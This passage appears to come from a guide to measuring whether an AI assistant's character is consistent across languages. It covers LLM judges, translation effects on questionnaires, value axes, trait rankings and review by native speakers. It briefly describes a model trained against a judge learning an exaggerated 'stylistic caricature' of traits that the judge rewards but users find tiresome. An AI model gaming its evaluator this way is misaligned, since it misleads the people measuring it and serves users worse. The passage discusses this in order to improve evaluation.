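Without further training, LLM judges fell short of the human raters. When they graded one reply at a time, their grades matched people's preferences, including ties, in 37% to 45% of cases. Showing them both replies together raised this to between 50% and 59%, and training on the dataset brought the best judge to 62.6%. Whitehouse and colleagues consider that judge's agreement with the ratings comparable to that of human annotators. The accuracy of a smaller trained judge ranged from 37.9% in Bangladeshi Bengali to 82.1% in Turkish,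 so average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a judge is usable in a particular language. Training a judge only on English ratings made it worse across the 47 varieties.

The researchers then used the smaller judge as a reward model to train Qwen 3 4B on fluency and both kinds of tone. They left that judge out of the evaluation and had three other judges and human raters compare the model's replies from before and after training.

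| Rater | Language varieties | Trained model wins | Trained model loses | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47 | 77.9% | 11.3% | +1.16 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 47 | 72.5% | 21.9% | +0.85 |
| Trained Llama 4 judge | 47 | 63.9% | 9.2% | +0.78 |
| Trained Llama 4 judge | 10 | 69.7% | 9.6% | +0.86 |
| People | 10 | 55.7% | 35.2% | +0.36 |

People also preferred the trained model, so the gain was real. But in the ten varieties that both people and the Llama 4 judge rated, the judge's ratings showed more than twice the improvement that people's did. People preferred the original reply about a third of the time, and the judge less than a tenth of the time. The researchers suspect that judges reward a "stylistic caricature" of native writing. In a test of character, the equivalent would be an assistant that exaggerates its warmth or bluntness enough for a judge to detect it easily,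 but users find it tiresome.

Using a different judge for the test therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. The Llama 4 judge had learned from the same human ratings as the judge used for training, so the two could share mistakes. Judges can also be biased towards models related to them. *Preference Leakage* (2025) finds that a judge favors models trained on data from the judge itself, from a model derived from it, or from another model in the same family. A developer should choose a judge from a different family than the model that generated its Hindi examples, and have people check the result.

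### How the wording of a question changes the result

A developer could give the model a personality or values questionnaire in each language instead of judging its replies. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains that such a comparison requires the questions to measure the same thing in every group, which psychologists call measurement invariance. A Hindi question that sounds more formal than the English one could produce a different answer even if the assistant's character were the same in both languages.

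Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, separated the effect of the questions from the effect of the rest of the prompt. They tested JEV, a model released in September 2026 that assigns a probability to each answer option and never writes text. JEV answered 24 questions about values while the prompt described the respondent as Saudi or American. They measured how far changing the nationality shifted the answers in the direction of the published difference between the two countries, with 100% meaning a shift equal to that difference.

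To find out which text mattered, they mixed the languages:

| Language of the description | English questions | Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| Arabic | 97.2% | 70.2% |

On average, asking the questions in Arabic lowered the score by 29.5 points. Putting the description and its instructions in Arabic lowered it by 3.9 points, and the true effect could be zero. In a related comparison, the difference between Saudi and American respondents on whether people should never break an organization's rules was clear in English but almost vanished in Arabic.

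The experiment used only the official Arabic translation, so it can't show whether the cause is Arabic itself or the way this translation words the questions. It also tested identities that the prompt assigned, not an assistant's own character. Even so, it gives a reason not to compare languages using only one translation of each question. Someone who had used Arabic for the whole prompt would have seen a large effect of language without knowing that nearly all of it came from the questions.

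*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that translation mattered less. It tested models on a 62-item political questionnaire in official and machine-translated versions. The differences between languages followed a very similar pattern across models with both versions, with correlations of at least 0.94 for Spanish and French, but the size of a difference could still change. In one comparison for Mistral Large, the shift on the social axis was 1.3 with one version and 2.3 with the other.

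For a before-and-after test, the developer should use the same wording both times, so that any constant effect of the translation doesn't change the measured fall in the gap. The translation can still affect the size of the gap that remains. To estimate by how much, the developer can commission two independent Hindi translations and compare their results. If the two differ by 0.15, a remaining gap of 0.10 between Hindi and English could be due to translation alone.

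Another weakness of questionnaires is that models often agree with whatever statement they are given. *GYROval* (2026) cites research in which such response habits account for 81% to 90% of the variation in models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. People who agree that they are outgoing usually disagree that they are reserved, but models tend to agree with both. If a model agrees more readily in Hindi than in other languages, it will seem to have more of any trait that the questionnaire describes positively. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) addresses this in six languages by varying the form of each question and whether its wording is positive or negative. It also interprets every answer both by a fixed rule that looks for certain words and by a judge that reads the sentence.

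### Measuring traits in each language

A model's ordinary replies are better evidence of its character than its answers about itself. Two existing methods use these replies, and a developer could run either in each language.

The first is Anthropic's value axes, which condense hundreds of value labels into a few scales. Anthropic suggests using them to check whether a change in character training shifts Claude's values as intended, and to monitor a model before and after release. Anthropic had to work with whatever users asked, but a developer testing a remedy can send the same requests in every language. The developer should build the axes once, before training, and keep each label's weight fixed.

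The test should also check that the axes mean the same thing in each language. In English, encouraging replies tend to be less rigorous. If Hindi replies often affirm the user warmly and then warn about the savings, warmth and rigor are not opposites in Hindi, and a reply with plenty of both could fall in the middle of the scale. Building a separate axis from the Hindi replies alone would reveal this.

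The other method is the test from *Open Character Training* that ranks traits by how often a model chooses to show them. The original test used 25,000 choices, so repeating it in 20 languages would take 500,000 replies per model. The developer could then calculate the correlation between the Hindi and English rankings before and after training.

Chance keeps that correlation below 1 even for identical characters, so the developer should also run the English test twice and treat the correlation between the two English rankings as the maximum. If that maximum is 0.95 and the remedy raises the correlation between Hindi and English from 0.70 to 0.85, it has closed 60% of the measurable gap. The rankings show only which traits the model favors over others. Candor could rank fifth in both languages and still be much weaker in Hindi, so this test complements the value axes but can't replace them.

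The developer also has to translate the trait names, and a word such as "teasing" can suggest something quite different in German. To check for this, the developer could use Asseri and Asseri's design, giving the instruction once in English and once in the language of the request. If the ranking changes a lot, the trait names are affecting the result.

### What speakers still have to check

Before the test, speakers of each language should read the requests and trait names and correct any that sound odd or mean something else. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), a personality test for models in eight languages, two researchers cross-checked a sample of the machine translations. Checking a sample can catch outright errors, but the Arabic result suggests developers should check every question, because a correct translation can still weaken the contrast the question is meant to measure.

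After the test, speakers should read a sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them. The most useful question to ask them is what the recipient of each reply would expect to happen to their savings. In the invented example, the share of Hindi replies that warn the user rose from 60% to 76%. With 200 replies from each model, the standard error of that rise is under five points, so speakers could detect it with far fewer replies than the warmth–rigor scale requires.

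If speakers read 20 replies an hour and earn $18 an hour, having two of them each read 200 replies from before training and 200 from after it costs $720 per language, or $14,400 for 20 languages. Adding the control would raise this to $21,600. The speakers' readings also show how often the judge agrees with them in each language. If the judge catches nine warnings in ten in English but only six in ten in Hindi, its Hindi scores shouldn't be used to decide whether the remedy worked.

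Speakers should also say whether the assistant has become rude, stilted or overbearing, since a judge may mistake any of these for the intended trait. The review of LLM judges recommends recording the speakers' language competence and which population they represent. Two students from Delhi may judge a reply's warmth differently from a shopkeeper in Patna. If the developer can find only one reader for a language and no judge that agrees with that reader, it should report that it doesn't know the size of the gap.
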